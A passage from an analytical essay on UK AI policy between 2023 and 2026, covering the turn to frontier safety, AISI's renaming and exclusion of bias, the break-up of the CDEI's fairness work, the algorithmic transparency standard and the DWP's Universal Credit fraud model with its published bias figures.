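Defenders also point to Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were among the most respected researchers in the field and whose concerns did not depend on a British adviser. Their support makes it hard to dismiss the concern as one held only by a few donors. But not all experts agreed. Neil Lawrence, then interim chair of the CDEI's board, appeared beside Hogarth at the Lords committee. In the same month that the government closed his board, he told The Record that talk of artificial general intelligence was "a misleading framing", because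 even someone who accepted the idea would still have to say what regulators should do about it now.

The last part of the reply is that ministers meet many people and don't give most of them what they want. Hogarth had called for a slower race to build powerful AI, but he got an institute that tests models and can't delay their release. If the network had captured the government, it would probably have obtained more. This objection is compatible with a more modest version of the view, in which advisers may have succeeded when their advice suited ministers and failed when it would have meant restricting companies.

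### Who had access in 2023

In May 2023 the chief executives of three frontier developers met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak together. Fairness researchers and civil society groups had much less access to the summit that autumn. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and people associated with the government's own AI Council.

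They complained that the summit was "a closed door event" about remote risks, and that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules. They wrote that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been sidelined. Their examples of present harm were firing by algorithm, unfair treatment of loan applicants because of their postcode, and discredited predictive policing. The CDEI had studied employment, finance and policing in its bias review three years earlier.

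The signatories called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", which implies that some groups were included. Clifford had said that the small venue limited the summit to 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The venue's size explains the number of places but not who received them. Many of the people left out spoke at the AI Fringe, a separate series of events around the country that gave under-represented groups a platform, where they could speak freely but could not address the ministers of 28 countries assembled at the summit.

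Unequal access is consistent with the network view but does not prove it. Once ministers had decided to hold a summit on frontier models, they were bound to invite the companies that built them, so the guest list may have followed from the agenda. Unequal access in April and May would be much better evidence, because the Taskforce's purpose had not yet changed and ministers could still consult the CDEI's board about bias.

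### Telling influence from agreement

When a minister does what an adviser recommended, the minister may have followed the advice or may have intended to do it anyway. In one case on the public record, the timing suggests influence, because ministers made safety research a key focus of the Taskforce less than four weeks after Sunak met the chief executives. But the March white paper had already mentioned existential risk, and the public statement on extinction came out between the meeting and the change.

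Dated documents could settle much of this. The most useful would be successive drafts of the Taskforce's remit from April to June, the briefing that officials wrote for Sunak before he met the chief executives, and a record of when Hassabis's briefing took place. Correspondence between Downing Street and Hogarth, Clifford or de Zoete before their appointments would show who proposed what. If officials had recommended a turn to safety before any of these people got involved, the network view would be much weaker. A draft that adopted an adviser's wording after an email from that adviser would be strong evidence of influence. Freedom of information law lets departments withhold much of their policy advice, and papers from 2023 are not normally due at the National Archives until 2043.

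Until then, the view's main prediction offers a partial test. If particular people put catastrophic risk on the agenda, it should become less of a priority when they leave. It remained a priority after two departures. Sunak left office in July 2024, and seven months later Kyle confirmed the institute's focus on serious risks. In 2025 AISI's founding director, Ollie Ilott, moved to a more senior post. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his temporary replacement was a former head of AI at GCHQ who had worked in government since 2007.

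Yet few of the original group have moved far from government AI work. Ilott now runs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, Leung is still AISI's vice-chair, and de Zoete has returned to lead the institute. His fellow director, Nate Burnikell, was head of safety in the 2023 Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Burnikell came from the civil service teams that dealt with Covid and with refugees from Ukraine, so frontier safety has at least become a career for officials with no earlier stake in it. The prediction can be properly tested only when ministers and directors who were not involved in 2023 have to decide what the institute is for.

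## The view that frontier safety suited the government

The political view is that ministers turned to frontier safety in 2023 because it was useful to them, regardless of who suggested it. Its supporters point to three advantages: Britain could lead the world in the subject, ministers could pursue it without passing a law, and they did not have to examine the state's own algorithms. Evidence is needed that each advantage mattered to ministers, because they might have cared about one and not the others.

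### World leadership after Brexit

British ministers wanted the country to lead the world on AI long before they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this ambition to Theresa May's government, which promised in 2017 to lead in the "safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed holding a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Boris Johnson told the United Nations in 2019 that Britain was a leader in "ethical and responsible technology", and his government's 2021 strategy aimed to make the country an AI superpower.

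This ambition helps to explain why Sunak held a summit, but not why he chose frontier models as its subject when his predecessors had wanted to lead on ethics. The most likely reason is that Britain faced less competition on frontier safety. By 2023 the European Union was well on the way to a law covering AI and fundamental rights, and companies would give its rules more weight than Britain's because its market is much larger. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain also lacked America's influence over the AI industry and China's economic weight. But no government had a team that could test frontier models, and Britain could build one with a budget of £100 million, far more than the EU or the United States set aside for their own versions. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

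Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, had already inferred from policy documents that ministers wanted a reputation for leadership, partly because it would attract AI companies. They published the article on 26 May 2023, more than three weeks before ministers put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce and announced its focus on safety, so they did not infer the motive from those decisions. One of them, Luciano Floridi, had sat on the CDEI's first board. They warned that Britain might become a "reluctant follower", and recommended giving existing regulators more power and capacity, and coordinating them better. This would also have been a way to seek leadership, but it would have been slower and much harder to present at a summit.

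Sunak also had personal reasons. On the day Sunak announced AISI, Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government suggested in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that a prime minister with perhaps a year left in office might see AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill also thought Sunak sincerely believed the subject mattered, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. The invitation to China supports the view that he was sincere, because he could have avoided a dispute with fellow Conservatives if he had only wanted good publicity. According to Ritchie and colleagues, some Conservatives opposed the invitation, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China.

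### Testing without regulating

Sunak's government had inherited a policy of light regulation. In July 2022 ministers had asked regulators to concentrate on serious risks rather than "hypothetical" ones and to prefer guidance to new rules. In a speech to the Royal Society in October 2023, Sunak said AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. If understanding has to come before legislation, a testing institute lets ministers act on AI while giving them a reason to delay new laws.

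Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto. According to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), ministers planned to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024 that would have forced companies to hand over large models to AISI for testing. Labour sources told the paper that ministers reconsidered after Donald Trump won the US election because they did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In February 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that there was "no bill at the moment".

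Even the planned bill may have been narrow. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

Two governments from different parties kept the institute without making testing compulsory, which suggests that voluntary testing is politically comfortable. But this does not show that ministers had to neglect bias to keep regulation light. The CDEI had asked mostly for guidance and coordination. The main exception was a mandatory transparency duty, which would have applied to the government itself. Ministers could also have doubled the CDEI's budget for a few million pounds a year without passing any law.

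### Other people's systems

The third advantage, and the most damaging if true, is that frontier testing examines products that mostly belong to American companies. Even DeepMind, based in London, has belonged to Google since 2014. Research on bias, by contrast, can end up examining a police force, a benefits office or the Home Office.

Campaigners and public-interest lawyers make this argument more often than scholars of AI policy do. *We've had dangerous AI with us for decades*, a City A.M. article that the privacy group Big Brother Watch carries on its website, complains that the government "conveniently sidestepped" the harm faulty systems were already doing. Its main example is facial recognition, which has made more mistakes with women and people of colour. *How not to be the face of an AI catastrophe*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, explains that the state's own systems matter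 so much because a public authority, unlike a company, can deport, fine or detain people, or take their children into care. The charity accepts that light regulation may suit private business, but argues that it is wrong for public authorities.

One of the best pieces of evidence for this view is the speech in which Sunak announced AISI. In it, he praised the public sector for using AI to clamp down on "benefit fraudsters". According to Byline Times (2023), he was referring to a £70 million service that the Department for Work and Pensions used for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. He wanted AISI to test companies' models because companies should not mark their own work, but he did not propose an equivalent for his own departments. The Home Office had already had to scrap an algorithm for sorting visa applications after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants took the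 department to court.

But the contrast between foreign products and the state's own systems is too simple. Two of the four sectors in the CDEI's bias review were private, and its public sectors did not include national welfare and immigration systems, the ones most likely to embarrass a minister. Ministers had also commissioned the review. Sanchez-Graells, in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit*, notes that some discussions at Bletchley seem to have applied to the simpler algorithms that public bodies already used. Frontier safety did spare ministers some awkward questions, but no public document shows that they chose it for that reason.

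### Paris, Munich and Anthropic

The renaming of AISI in February 2025 is the best available test of the government's motives, because motives are easier to judge from a single decision than from a change that took months. Ministers publicly changed the institute's remit within days of pressure from abroad, and explained why.

Early that week, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. On 11 February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told them that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. He wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias" and said American AI must not become a tool for censorship. The Law Gazette reported that he also warned governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept".

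About 60 countries signed the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States refused. Downing Street said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that "this isn't about the US". It said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons in a letter to a peer five months later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told the BBC it was hard to find anything specific in the declaration for the government to disagree with.

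On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced the new name and an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI assistant, Claude, could improve public services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with AISI on testing. A unit of Kyle's department other than AISI made the agreement, and ministers hoped to reach similar ones with other companies.

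Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, read the sequence as Britain "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, gave a more careful account of the refusal to sign, attributing it partly to alignment with Washington and partly to Britain's existing preference for light regulation. Commentators also suggested that Britain wanted to avoid American tariffs, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*.

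### What the renaming changed

Ministers gave the institute a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. The press release said AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The table compares the four areas the UK government gave the institute in November 2023 with Kyle's remarks in Munich and with the press release.

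| Area in the 2023 mandate | February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons | Kept, with more work on crime and closer links to defence |
| Strength of companies' safeguards | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept |
| Effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Bias excluded; other social effects not mentioned as a priority |

Some early coverage missed the third row. Meyer thought the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI getting out of control. But Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". The first grants after the renaming covered the oversight and control of AI systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

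Ministers promised that AISI would not work on freedom of speech, although they had never asked it to and the subject was not among its 2023 priorities. Britain had its own arguments about online speech, but the promise came three days after Vance complained about censorship and ideological bias, and it reads like an attempt to reassure Washington.

### The ministers' defence

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. On 24 February, he told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that his department's work on bias and discrimination took place outside the institute (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Hogarth agreed that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

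This defence is a largely fair description of the staff's work by 2025. AISI had published its two bias studies a year earlier and had then moved on to other social effects. It had not dropped bias entirely; Meyer notes that it had invited grant applications on social risks, including AI that reinforces bias in transport or emergency services. But the defence is wrong about the mandate, since the founding document included bias and stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

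Most of the move away from bias happened before Trump's election in November 2024, so it cannot have been a response to him. His return may explain why ministers officially excluded bias after research had gradually moved away from it, and why they announced the exclusion that week.

In Munich Kyle also argued on principle that AISI's staff, as scientists rather than politicians, should not be deciding "what counts as bias or discrimination". He was right that somebody accountable should decide which inequalities the law tolerates. But scientists can measure a difference without ruling on whether it is acceptable, as AISI had done in its study of career advice.

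He also told Onwurah in his letter that the change met "public expectations", but gave no polling to support this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, called the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants".

### Objections from two institutes

Birtwistle told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. This argument appealed to ministers' own interests, because Kyle wanted people to trust AI enough to use it. Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for dealing with these harms. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias instead of AISI, but had received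 no reply by the time he published. Kyle gave Parliament an answer ten days later, though it does not settle whether the other teams did the work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute supported its case with the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Kyle's department had helped produce the report, and he cited it to explain why AISI should study loss of control. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) says the report classes both bias and loss of control as risks from malfunctions. Kyle nevertheless excluded bias from AISI's work.

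The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected for a different reason. In its statement, chief AI scientist Khlaaf (2025) worried about armed forces and security agencies using frontier models, which have security flaws and may leak sensitive training data to an adversary. She did not mention bias. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to such systems being approved too early. She argued that independent evaluation must be insulated from partnerships with industry.

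Her warning applied to the arrangement ministers had just announced. One part of Kyle's department would test Anthropic's models while another explored using them in public services. Kyle now had a reason to hope that the test results would be good, though this does not mean that AISI's scientists would go easy on the company. He also reassured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

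### How far Britain followed Washington

Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, thinks the renaming was part of a joint British and American effort to remove the language of AI safety. She found that AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and had dropped phrases such as "unequal outcomes". Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, but the other members rejected the proposal.

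Events since then show a looser alignment with the United States. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 and the United States renamed its own in June, so Kyle was anticipating American policy at least as much as copying it. Britain later helped lead two of the network's joint testing exercises that the Americans skipped. Rachovitsa expected AISI's new agenda to leave little room for research on society, but the institute was still doing such work in May 2026, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included societal resilience.

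Britain also kept the part of the agenda that Vance had mocked when he told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A government that only wanted to please him could have stopped studying loss of control, but Kyle kept that work and asked AISI to test models from every country, open or closed. Kyle did credit American companies with taking security seriously, and said AISI could not discuss the results of those tests publicly. Ministers seem to have dropped the subjects that would most annoy Washington and whose loss would least affect AISI's work.

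### The Alan Turing Institute

Five months after the renaming, Kyle put similar pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute. Its researchers had helped the Council of Europe develop a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights.

In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, asking him to prioritise "defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* reported. He also wanted new leaders who reflected that purpose, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Kyle acknowledged that the Turing was independent, but pointed out that it relied on public money.

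In August, staff told the Charity Commission in a complaint that the institute might collapse because Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding (BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*). The Turing was receiving £100 million from the government. On 15 August its leaders agreed to do more work on defence and security (Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025)). The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned within weeks.

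Kyle left the department in a reshuffle that September, but the institute continued in the direction he had set, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio.

UnHerd (2025) instead argued that the Turing had brought its troubles on itself, since researchers and former staff had long criticised it for having little impact and failing to prepare the government for major advances in AI. Poor performance would justify cutting projects or replacing managers, but it would not explain why Kyle wanted defence work in particular.

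The Turing's experience suggests the change in February involved more than one institute's name. But defence research and frontier safety are different subjects, and building military capability can create new risks. By 2025 ministers favoured security in general, and frontier safety did well partly because AISI could present much of its work as security.

### Warnings that ministers might not want

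The political view fits the events of 2026 less well. Ministers still wanted American investment in AI, and in early 2025 the ambassador to Washington, Peter Mandelson, had reportedly drafted plans to make Britain its main hub. Yet AISI reported that OpenAI's models could break into the institute's hardest network, and the Prime Minister warned MPs about AI that nobody could be sure of controlling. An institute that existed to suit ministers might have been expected to keep quiet about the dangers of the investors' products.

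Alarming results have some uses for a government, however. Granados Hernández argues in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that AISI has won respect in Washington and Brussels, and that London is the best place to get an independent appraisal when the next crisis comes. Three days after Andy Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) that he would have to balance domestic priorities with rising geopolitical tension. An institute that other governments need would help him do that.

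Both replies may be true, but together they make the view too easy to defend. If ministers benefit from AISI's silence because it protects investment, and from its warnings because they raise Britain's standing, nothing AISI publishes could count against the view, so its supporters need to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

The view's most useful prediction is that the institute's remit will follow ministers' needs, changing around elections, summits and trade disputes, whatever its tests find. The removal of bias from the remit in February 2025 fits this well, since no test result had shown that bias mattered less. Ministers also met little resistance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two changes to AISI's mandate in its first 15 months, and no Act of Parliament prevented either. The institute's current mission, according to the UK government's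 *AI Security Institute*, is to help governments understand "the risks posed by advanced AI". A minister could bring bias back without rewording that mission, and a scandal over a frontier model in the benefits system would be a strong reason to do so.

The prediction fits the core of the remit less well, because cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control have stayed in it under three prime ministers with different needs. A harder test would come if AISI found a serious danger in a model just as its developer was deciding whether to invest billions of pounds in Britain. The political view predicts that ministers would then narrow the institute's work or delay its findings.

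## Whether the fairness work was dropped, moved or crowded out

When Kyle took bias out of AISI's remit in February 2025, he said his department was dealing with it elsewhere. A month earlier, the department had broken up the unit that did most of that work. One way to test his claim is to follow each of the unit's main jobs: getting public bodies to disclose their algorithms, helping businesses check AI systems, funding research on bias, and bringing in outside advice.

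### Where the teams went

On 22 January 2025 DSIT announced that it had split up the RTA Unit, sending algorithmic transparency to GDS, AI assurance to the AI Opportunities Unit and research on public attitudes to a digital inclusion team. At GDS the transparency staff joined a data ethics team from the Central Digital and Data Office, which had set digital policy for departments. The two teams had run the ATRS together, so merging them made sense.

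None of these new homes had bias as its main subject. In its farewell post, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit said the changes would put specialists "close to work to drive adoption of AI". An expert working alongside the people building a system can catch a problem before launch, which an outside reviewer seldom can, but that expert also works for managers who want the system launched.

Kyle's two examples of this work were AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Assurance has continued, and in June 2026 the government launched a consortium on it with BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives its aims as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow. An assurance check can cover bias, but a customer may only want to know whether a system is accurate or secure, so continued work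 on assurance doesn't show that anybody is checking for bias.

### Four grants for work on bias

The Fairness Innovation Challenge dealt directly with bias. It opened on 16 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, with up to £400,000 in funding, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The Open University, one of the winners, said four of the 75 bids succeeded. The final funding was just over £465,000, and DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes what the winners did with it.

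Coefficient Systems, a software company, tested whether language models rank job applicants fairly. Its researchers wrote eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, gave them names associated with different sexes and ethnic groups, and asked each model to rank them 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but which groups they favoured depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a senior software post. A test on only one job could therefore have misrepresented that model's bias.

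Researchers at King's College London examined a model that predicts which hospital patients will have a cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, they found that it did worse for people with short medical histories, who were often younger. Women were also under-represented in the training data, partly because doctors had missed cardiac risk in women in the past. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines. The new version remained accurate for patients with short histories, and clinicians agreed with it in about 90% of test cases.

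The Open University found varying degrees of gender and disability bias in a system that alerts tutors to struggling students. The Alan Turing Institute tested a model that judges whether financial news is good or bad. It found no significant difference between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, though the model's performance on real news was inconsistent. DSIT still concluded that all four projects had detected some bias, which is a generous reading of the Turing's result.

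The challenge, one of Kyle's two examples, ended in March 2025, weeks after he cited it. When DSIT published the findings that December, it called them "a strong foundation for future work" but announced no further grants. The recruitment project also did not fit Kyle's division of work, because it tested general-purpose language models, which are AISI's speciality.

### How the transparency standard became compulsory

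The ATRS grew out of the CDEI's proposal for a transparency duty and was voluntary when it came out in November 2021. Departments, councils, police forces and regulators tried it. In February 2024 ministers announced that central government would have to use it, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), and the rollout began the next month.

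A record opens with the tool's name, a short description and a contact address. The organisation then names the responsible official and any supplier, explains why it uses the tool and what else it considered, and describes how staff review the results and how people can appeal. The rest covers the model, its data, its performance and any assessment of its risks. The record has no field specifically for error rates by group, so the benefits office in the opening example could complete every field without revealing the gap between its two groups.

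The requirement covers government departments and arm's-length bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting the public, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. Councils and police forces are only encouraged to take part, although local government and policing were the two public sectors in the CDEI's bias review. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to leave out information that might endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people cheat the system.

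This is government policy, not law, so no regulator can fine a department for ignoring it. The main sanction is financial. In February 2025 the government added the ATRS to its digital spend controls, under which departments seek central approval for large technology projects (PublicTechnology, *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls*, 2025). This gives central government some leverage over new tools, but less over those departments have already paid for. An official on the project told the Open Government Partnership, an international transparency body, that an agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records".

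The voluntary standard had produced very little. Of the 59 records that existed in May 2025, 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months and only six in the first two and a half years, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In January 2025, PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) had counted 33, of which 18 came from central government. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the total at 125 by spring 2026. The highest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies, is in Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus*. Ministers sometimes gave outdated figures. In November 2025, six months after the count of 59, Ian Murray told Parliament that there were "over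 36", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

By the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded arm's-length bodies and tools identified later, and each department decided which of its own tools counted. Nobody can therefore say what share of the government's algorithms the records cover. Some records have little to do with fairness, such as the Met Office's record of its weather-forecasting supercomputer. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service studied whether the records improved public understanding and trust, but its summary of that work gives no results.

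Kyle's claim holds up best for the transparency work, which moved to GDS intact and grew there. Most of the records appeared after ministers closed the CDEI's board and dropped its name. But the requirement is narrower than the one the CDEI wanted, which would have covered every public body and included the steps taken to treat people fairly.

### A fraud model in the benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real version of the model in the opening example. People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance before their first payment. In 2024/25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. A machine learning model scores requests for risk of fraud and refers the riskiest to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee also gets some low-risk requests chosen at random, and isn't told which requests the model referred.

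The public found out about this slowly. The National Audit Office confirmed the model's existence in July 2022. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* says the department had previously refused to give details despite many freedom of information requests. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that Public Law Project, a charity, later obtained an internal analysis that found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee drew on the charity's evidence and criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the model's effects. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says the department then promised to publish its analysis.

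It did so in July 2025, in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The department compared how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the employee refused the advance. In the table, a figure of 2 means twice the rate in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Rate of referral | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
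| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

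The figure of 49 is less alarming than it looks, because people over 66 made up only 0.1% of the cases. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more serious, because the model referred them much more often than people aged 35 to 44 and was wrong about them more often.

The department did not publish the underlying rates, but an example shows how the two columns combine. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and half of those referrals are correct. Then 50 people are wrongly suspected. On the same assumptions, the model would refer 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and only 29% of those referrals would be correct. About 199 people would be wrongly suspected, about four times as many as in the younger group.

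DWP took it as a good sign when a group's referral rate and the share of its referrals that were correct were both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. It accepted that the figures for older people and non-UK nationals failed this test, and decided to retrain the model. But the test is unreliable. Couples passed because the model referred them slightly less often than single people and was also correct less often. If the model referred 100 of every 10,000 single claimants and was correct about half of them, it would refer 83 of every 10,000 couples and be correct about only ten. It would therefore wrongly refer 73 couples, compared with 50 single people.

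DWP measured only one characteristic protected by equality law, which was age. It had too little data on race, sex and disability, because fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had given usable answers to its optional equality questions. The CDEI had found the same shortage of data in other organisations in 2020. DWP says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it. DWP used the American four-fifths rule to decide which differences were large enough to matter, despite the CDEI's doubts about the rule's value in Britain.

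DWP concluded that concern about unfair treatment was minimal and kept using the model. It pointed out that the model was about three times as effective as a control sample at finding fraud, that a person always made the decision, and that a wrongly referred claimant typically waited only one extra day. The delay figure covers only people whom an employee then approved, so it leaves out honest people whom an employee refused. The gains are also modest. The model correctly flags about 2,300 requests a year, less than 0.2% of the total, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. In that article, a researcher from the Public Law Project questions whether this is proportionate.

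DWP published the model's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025, more than three years after the auditors had confirmed that the model existed. It withheld 17 fields under the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, including how often it uses the model, how the model is built and how well the training data represents claimants. Some secrecy is reasonable because fraudsters might exploit some of this information, but outsiders can hardly judge whether a model is biased without knowing what data it was trained on. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

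Auditors, a charity and MPs pressed for disclosure, and the ATRS record was published last. Even so, the published analysis contains results from a working government system broken down by group, which the CDEI's review never had.

### Outside advice after the board

Ministers did not announce a replacement for the CDEI's board until January 2025, and the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met on 2 March 2026. Its chair, Jeni Tennison, runs Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over how organisations use data. The 14 other members include Neil Lawrence, the last interim chair of the CDEI's board, and Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress, who had criticised the influence of technology companies at Bletchley.

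The panel's members are unpaid, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) expects one or two hours a month from them. They can examine government AI projects in detail, but departments do not have to submit any. In its terms of reference, GDS calls the panel "an informal stakeholder group" whose advice ministers are free to ignore. Tennison describes it in GDS's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) as a pilot that "cannot provide assurance" about whether public bodies are behaving responsibly. Fairness is one of the panel's many concerns, alongside security, value for money and the environment.

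At its second meeting, on 3 June, the panel spent a good deal of time on the ATRS and on how the government tells people it is using AI. It also reviewed Gov Voice, a project to use AI voices in government call centres, and heard about AI tutors for schoolchildren, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026). These are useful subjects for an adviser because the projects are at an early stage, when officials can still change them. The summary does not include the panel's recommendations, so we cannot tell whether anyone followed them.

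Seven weeks later Burnham abolished DSIT, whose ministers the panel advised. The panel and GDS now belong to DCMS, while the Cabinet Office leads much of the work the panel was set up to advise on. Murray, who attended the first meeting, is a minister at DCMS, so the panel still has a contact in government. The latest meeting summary GDS has published is for June. The panel's first term ends in March 2027, when it is due to submit a final report and officials will recommend whether it should continue.

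### The regulators

Kyle's division of work also relied on the two regulators with powers over biased algorithms, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Both advised the four projects in the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The commission had made AI a priority in its plan for 2022 to 2025 and told DSIT it hoped to learn enough from the projects to improve its regulation.

The regulators have also taken on individual cases. The commission helped fund a claim by a Black Uber Eats courier over the company's facial recognition checks, and the case settled in 2024. That year the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and found that some tools let employers filter out applicants with protected characteristics. The CDEI described these kinds of problems in 2020, but the regulators could do more about them.

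But both have far wider duties than AI. The ICO covers all personal data, and the commission covers human rights and every kind of discrimination. The commission says it concentrates on cases where the risk is greatest and where it is well placed to make a difference, so it leaves other cases alone. Neither regulator took over the CDEI's role of surveying a whole sector and advising ministers on it. When DSIT closed, it was unclear which department would be responsible for the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

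### Money and staff

Frontier safety might have crowded out the fairness work by taking its money and people, or ministers' attention. The table compares the known resources for each. The figures are not fully comparable, because some are headcounts, some are full-time equivalents, and the frontier figures count only technical staff.

| Financial year | Data ethics and fairness | Frontier safety |
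|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | £2.5 million | No body yet |
| 2020/21 | Not known | No body yet |
| 2021/22 | £4.5 million; 46 people (2021) | No body yet |
| 2022/23 | Budget not known; 29.9 full-time equivalents at year end | No body yet |
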